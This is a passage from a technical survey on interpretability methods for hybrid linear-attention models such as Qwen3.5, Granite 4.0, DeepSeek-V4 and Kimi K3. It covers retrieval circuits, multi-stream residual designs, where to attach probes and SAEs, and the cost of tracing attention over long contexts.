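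Blocking a token is the hardest of these to replace exactly. In a softmax head, a researcher can stop "today" from attending to "cat" while still letting every other token attend to it. In a linear layer, skipping the update for "cat" hides it from all later tokens. To hide it only from "today", the researcher has to keep a second copy of the state, computed without "cat", and use it for that one query.

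Kimi Linear is a sensible place to try the replacements. It has 48 billion parameters, and K3 is essentially a scaled-up version of it, according to Raschka. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, 2025) announced the release of the pretrained and instruction-tuned weights, along with the code for its linear attention. A researcher could compute the model's implied weights, skip the updates of the tokens with the highest weights, and check whether the output changes as predicted.

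## Do induction and retrieval circuits survive in hybrid models?

Researchers can still patch a head's output in hybrid models, so they can look for the induction circuit, the best-studied circuit in ordinary transformers. Hybrids may lack this circuit because it relies on precise attention to single earlier tokens, and most layers of a hybrid keep only a fixed-size summary of the text.

### One lookup, step by step

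Suppose a text contains "Anna Oslo" and later comes back to "Anna". A model that continues the pattern predicts "Oslo". The example comes from Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, and the mechanism is the induction circuit. On the prompt "Anna Oslo Ben Rome Anna" it works as follows:

1. Carry. An early layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The residual stream at "Oslo" now contains a trace of "Anna", and at "Rome" a trace of "Ben".
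2. Match. In a later layer, an induction head computes a query from the last "Anna" and compares it with the key at every position. The key at "Oslo" fits best because of the trace of "Anna".
3. Copy. The head adds the value from "Oslo" to the residual stream at the last position, which raises the logit of "Oslo".

If the match score is 4 at "Oslo" and 0 at the other four positions, softmax gives "Oslo" a weight of 0.93, so the head copies almost nothing else. Without the carrying step, the last "Anna" would match the first "Anna", and the head would copy the name instead of the city.

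In an ordinary transformer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position, and it has to be in an earlier layer than the induction head. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) shows both kinds of head forming in a small model. At training step 120, no head had either pattern. By step 200, after a sharp drop in the loss, the heads in one layer attended to the previous token and those in the next layer were induction heads. The latent-attention model that S and colleagues trained had the same order, with previous-token heads forming in layers 1 to 5, well before the layer with the induction heads.

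### What ordinary transformers established

Olsson and colleagues (2022) linked the circuit to in-context learning, a model's ability to use its prompt to perform better. In the attention-only models they studied, which had one to three layers, induction heads appeared abruptly during training, just as the models became much better at predicting late tokens in a text than early ones. Removing the heads reduced that advantage. According to Barez and colleagues, the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but the principle stays the same.

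Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested 12 GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they fed each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, so that only the repetition could help the model predict. They measured each head's attention from tokens in the second half to the tokens that had followed their copies in the first half. All 12 models had induction heads, mostly in the early and middle layers.

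Induction heads mattered less than expected for learning a task from examples. Yin and Steinhardt gave models ten worked examples and a new case, then disabled some of the attention heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads did about as little damage as disabling random heads, as long as the best function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate, were left intact. In the smallest model, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally. So even within ordinary transformers, a circuit can persist while the model comes to depend on it less. The research firmly established only the lookup itself, and the evidence from hybrids is also mostly about lookups.

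### Retrieval depends on the remaining softmax layers

The simplest test is to switch off a hybrid's softmax attention. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) reports that doing this in RecurrentGemma 2B and 9B and in Jamba-Mini-1.6 reduced accuracy at finding a fact in the prompt to 0%. Keeping only 15% of the softmax heads was enough for near-perfect retrieval.

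*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov et al., 2026) tested the two kinds of memory in Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 separately. After reading a text, a model had to answer using only the keys and values stored by softmax attention or only the fixed-size state of the linear layers. Exact retrieval kept 64–98% of its full accuracy with the keys and values but fell to zero with the state. The language of the answer survived 70–80% of the time with the state but only 1% of the time with the keys and values. When the keys and values came from one text and the state from another, the model took its answer from the first text and its language from the second.

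*Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports a similar division in Qwen3.5, where softmax attention contributes more to answering questions about a text and the linear layers contribute more to predicting ordinary text. Steering also worked mainly through softmax attention in both hybrids tested in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025).

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, describe the lookup in more detail as a mechanism they call Gather-and-Aggregate. In a multiple-choice question, a gather head writes a summary of each option at the line break that ends it. An aggregate head in a later layer then attends from the last position to these line breaks and draws mainly on the one for the correct option. This resembles induction, except that the gather head summarizes a whole segment, while the carrying step in induction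 moves a single token.

In Llama 3.1 8B, gathering and aggregating depend on very few heads. Bick and colleagues removed every layer after layer 17, and every head in layers 16 and 17 except one gather head and one aggregate head. The model still scored 66% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Removing either remaining head lowered that score to about 25%, which is chance, while the score on other knowledge tests stayed at 39%.

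The study found the same mechanism in two models with no softmax attention, Llamba-8B and Falcon-Mamba-7B, though their attention spreads more widely around the right position. The shortened Llama needed one aggregate head to reach 98% of its MMLU score, while Llamba needed two to reach 95% and Falcon-Mamba needed four to reach 86%. Llamba's gather and aggregate heads are in layers 16 and 17, as in Llama, which isn't surprising because its developers trained it to imitate Llama layer by layer. Falcon-Mamba is better evidence because it was not trained to imitate another model in this way. Its heads are in layers 35 and 36 of 64.

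In Zamba2-7B, a hybrid with about six linear layers for each softmax attention layer, the softmax layers do the aggregation. When Bick and colleagues stopped nine softmax heads from aggregating at the last position, MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%. Scores on other knowledge tests stayed at about 70%, so the intervention had not damaged the model in general.

### Linear layers decide what to look up

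Switching off softmax attention shows that retrieval needs it, but not whether the linear layers also take part. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) tested this with prompts that list eight dictionary pairs such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", ask for the value of "mango", and begin the answer, so that the next token should be "wood". There were 100 prompts in each of three formats. The main experiments used two Qwen3.5 models, whose linear layers use Gated DeltaNet, and two Granite 4.0 models from IBM, whose linear layers use Mamba-2.

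Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers, numbered from 0, in a repeating pattern of three linear-attention layers followed by one softmax-attention layer. Zeng and colleagues cut the model off after each layer in turn. Retrieval accuracy stayed at chance until they included softmax layer 19, which they call the reader. Adding that layer raised accuracy 67% of the way from chance to the full model's level.

They then set the linear attention output of one block at a time to zero. Without the first block, accuracy fell to 0.01. Without layers 16 to 18, the block immediately before the reader, the reader's attention to the correct entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06 and the correct answer's lead in the logits halved. Accuracy still stayed at 1.00 because softmax layers 23 and 27 made up for the loss.

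To test what the block of layers 16 to 18 does, the team ran two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, such as one about "banana" and one about "ginger". They saved the block's output at the last position of the "banana" prompt and wrote it into the "ginger" prompt. The model then gave the value of "banana" in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the format. Transplanting any other block never changed the answer this way.

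Zeng and colleagues call the first block Encode and layers 16 to 18 the Address block. Encode seems to do something simple for this task, since replacing it with a linear map applied to each token separately did not reduce accuracy. The same replacement made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the block must also do other things.

One experiment mixed runs with and without the Address block to test whether the block affects the reader's query or its keys. With a query computed without the block, the reader picked the correct entry in only about half the prompts. With keys computed without it, the reader always picked the correct entry. The block therefore mainly builds the query. Copying only the block's fixed-size state, taken just before the last token, from one prompt to the other also redirected 99% of the answers. The key here, "mango", is a few tokens before the end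 of the prompt, whereas in the "Anna" example the key is the last token. The state of the linear layers holds "mango" until the softmax layer uses it.

Researchers often patch one layer at a time, which would find the mechanism in Granite 4.0 1B but miss it in Qwen3.5-9B. In Granite, transplanting one layer of the Address block redirected 93% of the answers. In Qwen, transplanting any single layer of the block never changed the answer.

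### Exchanging blocks between models

Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 and IBM trained Granite 4.0 separately, with different kinds of linear attention. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless moved the Address block from one model into the other. The two models represent information in different coordinates, so the team fitted linear maps to translate between their activations, without changing either model's weights.

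| Address block from | Put into | Accuracy with the block removed | Accuracy with the donor's block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Granite 4.0 1B | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| Granite 4.0 1B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.0 7B | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Granite 4.0 7B | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.46 |

To test whether the fitted maps could have produced the recovery themselves, the team ran two controls, one with a linear map alone and one with the donor's block but its linear attention switched off. Neither scored above 0.30 in any pairing, so most of the recovery in the successful exchanges came from the donor's linear attention.

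The transfer from Granite 4.0 7B to Qwen3.5-9B worked poorly. The team cut Qwen off after layer 19 so that later layers could not compensate, and the intact model had an accuracy of 0.75 with this cutoff. The donor's block recovered only a little of that accuracy. Granite 4.0 7B uses two Address blocks with a softmax layer between them, and the team ran them in sequence without that layer. The team suggests that a computation spread over several parts is harder to transfer.

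These exchanges are strong evidence for weak universality, the idea that separately trained models learn similar algorithms. They also show that similar algorithms can have different layouts, which makes it harder to apply the details found in one model to another.

The layout also changes with model size. Zeng and colleagues compared six Qwen3.5 models. In the four with up to 9 billion parameters, one Address block guides three readers, and transplanting it redirects 70% to 100% of answers. In the two larger models, no single block can redirect retrieval. Qwen3.5-27B uses five blocks between layers 32 and 50, which together redirect 98% of answers. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an MoE model with 3 billion active parameters, uses three blocks, which together redirect 75%.

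Zeng and colleagues trace this to the connection between readers. In the smaller models, the first reader influences the later ones, so whatever steers the first also steers the rest. The larger models lack this connection, and different blocks steer different readers. A researcher who developed the one-block transplant on the 9B model and applied it to the 27B model would wrongly conclude that the circuit had disappeared.

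Removing the blocks would mislead in another way. The 27B model still answers every question correctly without its five Address blocks, but the 35B model's accuracy falls to 0.34 without its three. With only two large models, which differ in both size and type, we can't tell whether expert routing causes this difference.

### The key at the value's position

The Address block supplies the query for the match. Cheng and colleagues studied the key matched against this query, which the softmax layer computes at the position of the value ("Oslo"). They call it the source key. They measured performance by the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a distractor such as "Rome".

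They first replaced the linear layers' output at the value's position with the output from a prompt where a different token came before the value. In Qwen3.5-4B, this reduced the margin by 1.44. They then kept the replacement but restored only the source key that layer 19 had computed in the original run. The margin recovered by 1.42, or 98.3% of the loss, on average over 200 pairs of prompts. Across the models they tested, restoring the value, the query or the keys at other positions recovered much less. The linear layers therefore contribute to this lookup almost entirely through the source key.

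Zeng and colleagues had identified the same softmax layer, layer 19, as the first reader in Qwen3.5-4B, using a different task and intervention. This agreement makes it less likely that either result is an artifact of its method.

Cheng and colleagues also trained hybrids of 79 million and 318 million parameters on web text. Restoring the source key recovered 98.9% of the loss in the smaller hybrid and 83.1% in the larger one, though the second figure is rougher because it sums the gains at two softmax layers. Restoring the key worked equally well in 79-million-parameter hybrids that use sliding-window layers instead of linear ones.

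In the linear hybrids that Cheng and colleagues trained, a short convolution in the linear layers replaces the previous-token head. This filter mixes each token's query, key and value with those of the few tokens before it. Recall collapsed when they removed the earlier tokens from the filter for queries, but removing them from the filter for values did little harm. A search for heads that attend to the previous token would not find this filter.

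A hybrid can do the lookup without the circuit. In very small models with strong linear memory, Cheng and colleagues found high recall but little carrying, because the linear layer retrieved the answer from its own state. A good recall score therefore does not by itself show that a hybrid has an induction circuit.

The carrying step sometimes has to reach further than one token. In "Anna chose Oslo" and "Ben chose Rome", the token before each city is the same, so the source key needs the name two places back. Sliding-window layers limit this reach. A layer with a window of W tokens can move information at most W − 1 places, so L such layers before the first softmax layer over the whole text can move it at most

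L × (W − 1) places.

Three layers with a window of two tokens can carry information forward at most three places. In a 79-million-parameter model of this design, the token three places back affected what these layers wrote at the value's position, while the token four places back had exactly zero effect. This limit hardly matters for a model such as gpt-oss, whose windows hold 128 tokens.

### Two lookups in a row

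*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) tested twelve models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and several hybrids, on questions that need two lookups. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model asked where the ball is must first find "Alice" and then use that name to find "garden".

At every layer, the researchers copied the residual stream at the last token into a different story, in which Alice was somewhere else. If the model then output Alice's location in the new story, the copied vector had contained her name rather than her original location. In all twelve models, the largest part of the change from name to location happened in a layer with softmax attention.

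Nvidia's Nemotron-H 8B has 4 softmax layers among the 28 that move information between tokens. Those 4 accounted for about 95% of this step on a version of the task with arbitrary keys and numbers, and eight heads in the last of them reproduced nearly the whole effect. Earlier linear layers had already carried the name to that point. In four hybrids, swapping the output of a few linear layers between a run about Alice and one about Bob shifted part of the lookup to Bob. These results support the division of labour that Zeng and colleagues found, on a different task and some different models from theirs.

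Kale and colleagues also found an exception to the claim that only softmax attention retrieves. Hybrids often end with several linear layers after the last softmax layer. The researchers replaced the memory of these final layers with memory from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. This raised the odds of Alice's new place over her old one in four of seven hybrids, by a factor of 2.7 in Nemotron-H 8B and by less in the other three. The top answer did not change, because the softmax layers had usually settled it by then.

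It is hard to predict which hybrids can do this. Nemotron-H 8B can, but the 47-billion-parameter version can't. Nvidia made Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 by pruning and distilling a 12-billion-parameter model, and the smaller model can do it although its parent can't. Even in Nemotron-H 8B, the effect disappeared when the stored facts were room numbers instead of places. A finding this detailed may not carry over between models from the same developer, let alone from a small hybrid to a frontier model.

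### Position or content

A model can look up an entry by its content, as in induction, or by its position in a list. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) examines whether how a model encodes position affects this choice. Llama 3.1 uses rotary encoding in every layer, rotating queries and keys so that their match score depends on the distance between tokens. Some newer models vary the encoding between layers or omit it in some.

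In one of Enouen and Galhotra's tasks, a prompt places 20 objects in boxes and asks where one of them is. They patched in activations from a second prompt, built so that following position and following content would lead to different answers. They then divided the number of times the patched model followed position by the number of times it followed content, so a higher ratio means more reliance on position.

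Over 29 tasks, the ratio was between 0.59 and 1.85 in the 13 models with rotary encoding throughout, and between 0.28 and 0.53 in the nine that vary it, including Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. The gap between the two groups is small, and the pattern does not hold on every task.

A comparison of three 665-million-parameter models trained with the same recipe supports this explanation. The model with rotary encoding and attention to the whole text in every layer had a ratio of 0.30 on the box task. Replacing half the layers with sliding-window layers raised the ratio to 0.40, and also removing rotary encoding from the remaining layers lowered it to 0.14. The shift towards content therefore comes from removing the encoding, not from the sliding windows.

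This shift improves performance on some retrieval tasks and worsens it on others. At a context of 16,000 tokens, the model without positional encoding in its global layers scored 80.8 on a task that asks for several matching items, while the fully rotary model scored 35.0. When the task was to find one key among similar ones that shared two of their four words, the model without the encoding scored 57.4 and the fully rotary model scored 84.6.

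The three linear hybrids that Enouen and Galhotra tested did not follow this pattern. Qwen3.5-4B had a ratio of 0.72, well inside the range of the fully rotary models, while RecurrentGemma 2B (0.59) and Granite 4.0 1B (0.60) were at the lower edge of that range. Granite's result is the most surprising because its softmax layers have no position encoding. In Granite and RecurrentGemma, nearly half of the answers matched none of the strategies that the test can recognise.

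Kimi K3 also has no position encoding in its softmax layers, so the pattern from the other 22 models would predict that it retrieves mainly by content. Granite is a reason to doubt that prediction, although Enouen and Galhotra call this analysis preliminary and the models are small.

### From small hybrids to Kimi K3

The circuit's function has survived in the hybrids studied so far. A softmax layer usually matches a query to a key and copies the information associated with that key, whether the linear layers use Gated DeltaNet or Mamba-2. However, the circuit's location and components have changed, and linear layers perform computations that researchers would expect to find in attention heads. Results from GPT-2 or Llama are therefore a good guide to which computation to look for in a hybrid, but not to where it happens.

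The evidence for this comes mostly from artificial tasks. Zeng and colleagues used dictionaries of eight entries with one-token answers, so they could change the question while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Problems this simple are rare in ordinary text. Cheng and colleagues searched samples of web text and Python code for passages that need two chained lookups, and found none that a model could not also handle by copying or from memory. A circuit that handles a dictionary perfectly may do little when a model reads a report or a codebase, just as induction heads turned out to matter less for learning from examples than their discoverers had thought.

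The models studied are also small. The largest models in which anyone has traced the Address blocks are the 27-billion-parameter dense model and the 35-billion-parameter MoE model. The source-key experiments used models of up to 4 billion parameters. At 47 billion parameters, Kale and colleagues tested only the final linear layers. None of these studies examined Kimi Delta Attention, which K3 uses, or any model close to K3's size.

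The lookup probably exists in K3, since it appears across several kinds of linear attention and in every size of Qwen3.5 that Zeng and colleagues tested. It is much harder to guess how many blocks build the query. If that work keeps spreading over more blocks as models grow, as it did from 9 to 27 billion parameters, many of K3's 23 blocks of linear layers could contribute, and a researcher would have to transplant them jointly to see any effect. Running that test first on Kimi Linear, K3's smaller predecessor, would take less compute.

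## What happens to methods that assume one residual stream?

Kale and colleagues traced a name through each of twelve models by copying one vector from a model's run on one story into its run on another. This works because a single residual stream carries everything that earlier layers computed at a token to later layers at that position. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 replace that stream in different ways.

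### Splitting the output into contributions

The final stream h is the sum of the token's starting vector e and the output o_c of every component c. The logit of a token t is the dot product of h with that token's row u_t of the unembedding matrix, so it is a sum too:

logit of t = u_t · h = u_t · e + Σ u_t · o_c.

Direct logit attribution splits a token's logit into a sum of contributions, one from each component. If an attention head's output has a dot product of 2 with the unembedding row for "Apple", the head raised the logit of "Apple" by 2. The split is exact when layer normalisation is held fixed, but it covers only direct effects, so a head that affects the output through a later head can score close to zero.

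The logit lens, applied to the residual stream after a middle layer, gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model processes the sequence A B C A B. The token C enters the lens's top 20 predictions at layer 6 and ranks first at the last layer.

The logit lens assumes that the middle of a model uses the same format as the end, which is one reason it may have given a poor reading of Llama 3.1 8B. *MicroLens* (2026) describes two corrections. The tuned lens trains a separate map for each layer. The J-lens uses the average effect that a small change at a layer has on the top of the model, estimated once on web text. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) used the logit lens because it studied how close each state already was to a readable answer, which the tuned lens can hide by compensating for processing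 still to come.

### Several streams that mix

The design that gives V4 its four vectors per position is called hyper-connections. The four vectors, or streams, start as identical copies. Attention and MoE parts count as separate layers here, and each one updates the set of streams x as follows:

x_(l+1) = H_res x_l + H_postᵀ F_l(H_pre x_l).

H_pre combines the streams into one vector, and the layer F_l processes it as usual. H_post distributes the result over the streams, and H_res mixes the old streams with each other.

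V4 uses manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), which Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) introduced in *mHC*. mHC keeps the entries of H_res non-negative and makes every row and column add up to one, because training often became unstable without this constraint. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the read weights in H_pre lie between 0 and 1 and the write weights in H_post between 0 and 2. The model computes all three sets of weights from the current streams, so they can differ from token to token.

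A small example with two streams and two layers shows how this affects attribution. It tracks only the part of each vector that points towards "Oslo", so each stream is a single number. Layer 1 writes an output of 2 to stream 1. In layer 2, each stream keeps 75% of its own value and takes 25% of the other's, and the layer writes an output of 4 to stream 2.

| Step | Stream 1 | Stream 2 | Part that came from layer 1 |
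|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| After layer 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 and 0 |
| After the mixing in layer 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| After layer 2 writes | 2.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 |

Suppose the model then combines the streams with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 before the unembedding. The logit is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 5.5 = 3.1. Of this, 1 comes from the start, 1.3 from layer 1 and 0.8 from layer 2. Ordinary attribution would assign 2 to layer 1 and 4 to layer 2, which ranks them in the wrong order.

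The correct contribution is always the ordinary one times a single number:

(r · H_L ⋯ H_(l+1) · w_l) × (u_t · o_c),

where w_l holds the layer's write weights, the H matrices are those of all later layers, and r holds the weights that combine the streams at the end. For layer 1 the multiplier is 0.65. All heads in one attention layer share a multiplier, so their ranking within the layer is safe, but comparisons between layers are not. As long as r has no negative entries, the multiplier can't turn a push towards "Oslo" into a push away from it. If r weights the streams equally, later mixing has no effect on the total, because it only moves a contribution from one stream to another.

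When the mixing matrices depend on the token, so does the multiplier on a layer's output. If layer 2 swapped the two streams at another token, layer 1 would contribute 0.4 there even if its output were the same. Recording the matrices gives an exact split of the layers' contributions at each token, but not a single number for how much a layer matters. A patch also changes the streams and therefore the matrices, so it needs the same pair of runs as in an MoE layer, one with the matrices free to change and one with them frozen.

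### How much V4-Flash mixes

*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded these weights in V4-Flash on 512 passages of web text. Most of the mixing happens in the first half of the model. The paper's figures imply that each stream takes on average about 9% of its content from the other three at each update in layers 0 to 21, and about 2% in layers 22 to 42.

They then changed the matrices and measured perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well. Removing the mixing from the later layers raised perplexity by 1.9%, and removing it from the early layers raised perplexity by 41%. Replacing each early matrix with its average over many tokens raised perplexity by only 0.2%. A single fixed matrix per update is therefore probably good enough for rough attribution in V4-Flash. However, nobody checked attributions directly, and an average over ordinary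 text could hide a few tokens where the matrices change a lot.

This may not hold for other models. *cmHC* (2026) found that the average matrix in a simplified form of mHC stays close to whichever arrangement of streams its starting values favour, so the weak mixing could be partly due to those values. The paper proposes a design that mixes more. According to Zhao and colleagues, Tencent's Hy4-preview instead carries its four streams forward without mixing them.

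The read and write weights are harder to simplify. A typical update in V4-Flash uses about two streams, but which two depends on depth. Streams 0 and 1 are the main source for 32 of the 44 reads in the first half of the network, and streams 2 and 3 for 36 of the 42 in the second. When the team kept only the two largest write weights for each token, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, barely moved (85.44 to 85.41), but the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 95.75 to 58.15. A researcher who ignored the weaker streams and tested only on multiple-choice questions would miss this drop.

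### Ablate and Rescue

Are the streams copies of each other, or do they specialise? Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a 781-million-parameter model with GPT-2's general design and four mHC streams to find out. Their main experiment had three steps:

1. They ran the model normally, saved every stream and froze the mixing weights.
2. At one layer, they set two of the four streams to zero and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved from the normal run, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.
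3. They restored one of the two streams and computed

recovery = 1 − (KL with one stream restored / KL with both at zero).

The table gives the average recovery over all layers.

| Streams set to zero | Restoring the lower-numbered one | Restoring the higher-numbered one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84% | 59% |
| 0 and 2 | 81% | 75% |
| 0 and 3 | 71% | 66% |
| 1 and 2 | 58% | 81% |
| 1 and 3 | 67% | 82% |
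| 2 and 3 | 73% | 72% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that streams 0 and 2 are redundant, since either can largely make up for the loss of both, and that streams 1 and 3 are unequal. A similarity measure had sorted the streams into two groups of similar streams in the middle layers, so two streams can look alike and still differ in how much the model depends on them. Studying one stream may therefore not show how the others behave.

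The case for a special link between streams 0 and 2 is weaker, because recovery is even more balanced between streams 2 and 3. The clearest pattern in the averages is that stream 1 matters least, whichever stream it is paired with. Every restored stream also recovered more than half of the loss, but this may reflect how disruptive it is to zero two streams at once as much as it reflects redundancy.

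In a separate patching experiment, the team swapped in single streams from prompts that differed by one word. Streams 0 and 2 had the largest effects, and stream 2 continued to affect the output well into the middle layers. The team had planned to track factual recall but found only 65 usable prompts among 21,919, so they measured changes in the whole output distribution instead. The model was trained on about 3.2 billion tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of V4-Flash's training data, and may not have learned enough for its streams to specialize.

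Training conditions seem to matter. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) found that a single stream came to dominate in models of 120 and 360 million parameters, supplying most of what the layers read and receiving most of what they wrote. V4-Flash has no such stream, so a small mHC model can be a poor proxy for a large one even though both use the same equations.

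### Attention Residuals

In an ordinary transformer, a late layer can't pick out what layer 3 wrote, because that output has disappeared into the total. The Kimi Team's *Attention Residuals* (2026) keeps earlier outputs separate and lets each layer choose a weighted average of them as its input:

h_l = Σ α_(i→l) v_i, where α_(i→l) is the softmax over i of q_l · norm(v_i).

Here v_0 is the token's starting vector, v_i is the output of layer i, and q_l is a vector learned for layer l. The weights depend on the token. Storing every output takes a lot of memory, so a block version sums the outputs within each block of layers and applies the weights to those sums. About eight blocks give most of the benefit. Kimi's diagram of K3 shows the block version, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another large model that uses it.

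Direct logit attribution still works well after this change. The output layer also takes a weighted average of the blocks, so each component's contribution is multiplied by the weight of its block. Suppose the starting vector, layer 1 and layer 2 contribute 1, 2 and 4 towards "Oslo" before weighting, and the output weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The logit is then 2.8, and layer 1 contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to it.

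The logit lens is affected more, because there is no running total to decode. The vector h_l is a mixture made for layer l, so decoding it shows what that layer receives rather than an intermediate prediction. A closer equivalent would be to apply the output layer's weighting to the outputs of the blocks finished so far and decode the result.

Patching can mislead in a similar way. If a researcher replaces h_l, only layer l takes the replacement as direct input, and later layers read from the stored blocks. The patch would seem to have little effect even at a position full of relevant information. To reproduce an ordinary residual stream patch, the researcher would have to replace the starting vector, every stored block and the partial sum of the current block.

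A layer's weights on earlier layers can be a poor guide to which of them it depends on. In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) tested this in a 0.6-billion-parameter model with the block version by removing one kind of source at a time and rescaling the remaining weights. The 200 test prompts asked for a value from a short list of keys and values. In the MLP layers, the starting vector had 23% of the weight and the current block had 60%. But removing the starting vector lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 6.4, while removing the current block lowered it by 1.3. The most recently completed block had about 9% of the weight, and removing it had almost no effect.

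Nearly all of the starting vector's effect came from the first third of the layers, which an average over depth hides. The model also got only 54% of the four-way choices right, so these results come from a task it could barely do. They are still a good reason to treat the weights, like attention patterns, as hints to test by intervention.

### Do features still have to be directions?

Probes, SAEs and steering all assume that concepts correspond to directions. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that a transformer's architecture makes this necessary. The argument assumes that layers add to one residual stream, and that attention heads and the unembedding read from it through fixed matrices. Such a matrix can extract a feature from the residual stream vector h only as a dot product w · h with some fixed w. Anything in h at right angles to w has no effect,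 so the relevant information must lie along w in every context.

This is correct but proves less than the title suggests, because the theorem covers only features that a linear step can decode. Their experiment is more informative. They replaced the unembedding of a two-layer transformer with an MLP and trained the model on division modulo 97. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some other training runs the model learned a linear representation, so a nonlinear output allows a nonlinear representation but does not require one.

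Hyper-connections and Attention Residuals do not use a single additive stream, but the core of the argument still holds. Both designs scale each vector by a single number and add the results, which never rotates a vector. A direction that one layer writes to stream 1 stays the same when some of it moves to stream 3. Each layer also still receives one vector, and its fixed matrices act on it as before.

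V4-Flash keeps four streams of 4,096 numbers at each position, or 16,384 numbers in total. A layer that reads the direction w from its input reads w from each stream, with weights that vary by token. In the full 16,384-dimensional space, the direction the layer reads can therefore change from token to token, but only within the four-dimensional subspace spanned by w in each stream.

### Where to attach SAEs and probes

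This suggests that the easiest place to attach an SAE or a probe is the vector that a layer receives, H_pre x_l in V4 or h_l in K3. It is a single vector of ordinary length, so existing code needs little change. But it contains only what that layer draws on. Information held in another stream or block for a later layer may hardly show up, so a failed probe there is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. Layer outputs are also single vectors, but they contain only what one layer has added.

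A method needs all the streams or blocks to cover everything. Alimaskina and colleagues came closest to testing this, with crosscoders that rebuild all four streams from one set of features. They trained the crosscoders at six layers of their smaller model and assigned each feature to the stream where its direction vector was longest. From layer 4 onward, most features belonged to the dominant stream. But that stream also had by far the largest activations, and the paper describes no rescaling, so the long vectors there may partly reflect activation size. They also did not compare the crosscoders with SAEs at other sites, and no such comparison seems to have been published for V4 or K3.

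Steering needs more care than reading. Adding a direction to a layer's input directly affects only that layer's output, so a lasting edit has to go into the streams or stored blocks. In V4-Flash, a direction added to stream 0 at layer 30 would mostly stay in that stream, because the late layers hardly mix the streams. Those layers read mainly from streams 2 and 3, so the edit could fail even if the direction was right. Adding the direction to all four streams avoids this problem. The refusal direction would be a sensible first case, since finding it doesn't require an SAE.

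## Do findings from short prompts hold in very long contexts?

Researchers have used short passages to find most of the circuits and features described so far. S and colleagues looked for induction heads in passages of 64 tokens, and Zeng and colleagues used dictionaries with eight entries. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scores feature descriptions on contexts of 1,024 tokens, which is common practice. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 can read a million tokens. The usual proxies lack expert routing, but they do have fairly long contexts. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, reads 128,000 tokens. Researchers could therefore study long contexts on familiar models, but the cost has deterred them.

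### The cost of tracing attention

An attention pattern has one entry for every pair of tokens, so its size grows with the square of the text's length. The table assumes two bytes per number.

| What a researcher stores or runs | 1,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern of one head | 2 MB | 2 TB |
| Patterns of all 2,304 softmax heads in Kimi K3 | 4.6 GB | 4,600 TB |
| Residual stream at one layer (4,096 entries per token) | 8 MB | 8 GB |
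| Runs needed to patch each position separately | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Half of each attention pattern is always zero because tokens can't attend to later ones, so leaving that half out would halve the figures in the first two rows. Even then, the patterns for about 50 prompts of a million tokens each would take as much storage as the whole Gemma Scope 2 project. The residual stream takes much less storage, so probes can be used at context lengths where attention analysis can't.

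Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Stream*, avoid storing full patterns. Their method works as follows:

1. It divides the text into blocks of, say, 32 tokens.
2. For each block of queries, it splits the earlier text into large sections, discards those with low match scores, and subdivides the rest until only k blocks remain.
3. It repeats this with different values of k to find the smallest for which the model still produces the same next two tokens.

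On reasoning traces of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method discarded 97–99% of the attention links. On a needle-in-a-haystack test, where a model has to find one planted sentence in a long text, it discarded 90–96% in Gemma 3 1B at up to 20,000 tokens. The paper presents the method as suitable for 100,000 tokens, but demonstrates it only on much shorter texts. Reproducing two tokens is also a lenient test, since nearby text alone may be enough to predict them.

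Details found at short lengths may not hold at longer ones. Rosser and colleagues looked for receiver heads, which concentrate their attention on a few earlier passages. Their method picked out different heads at different context lengths in the same model, and the heads became harder to identify as the text grew. We can't tell whether the model used different heads or the measure became less reliable.

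### Attention thins out

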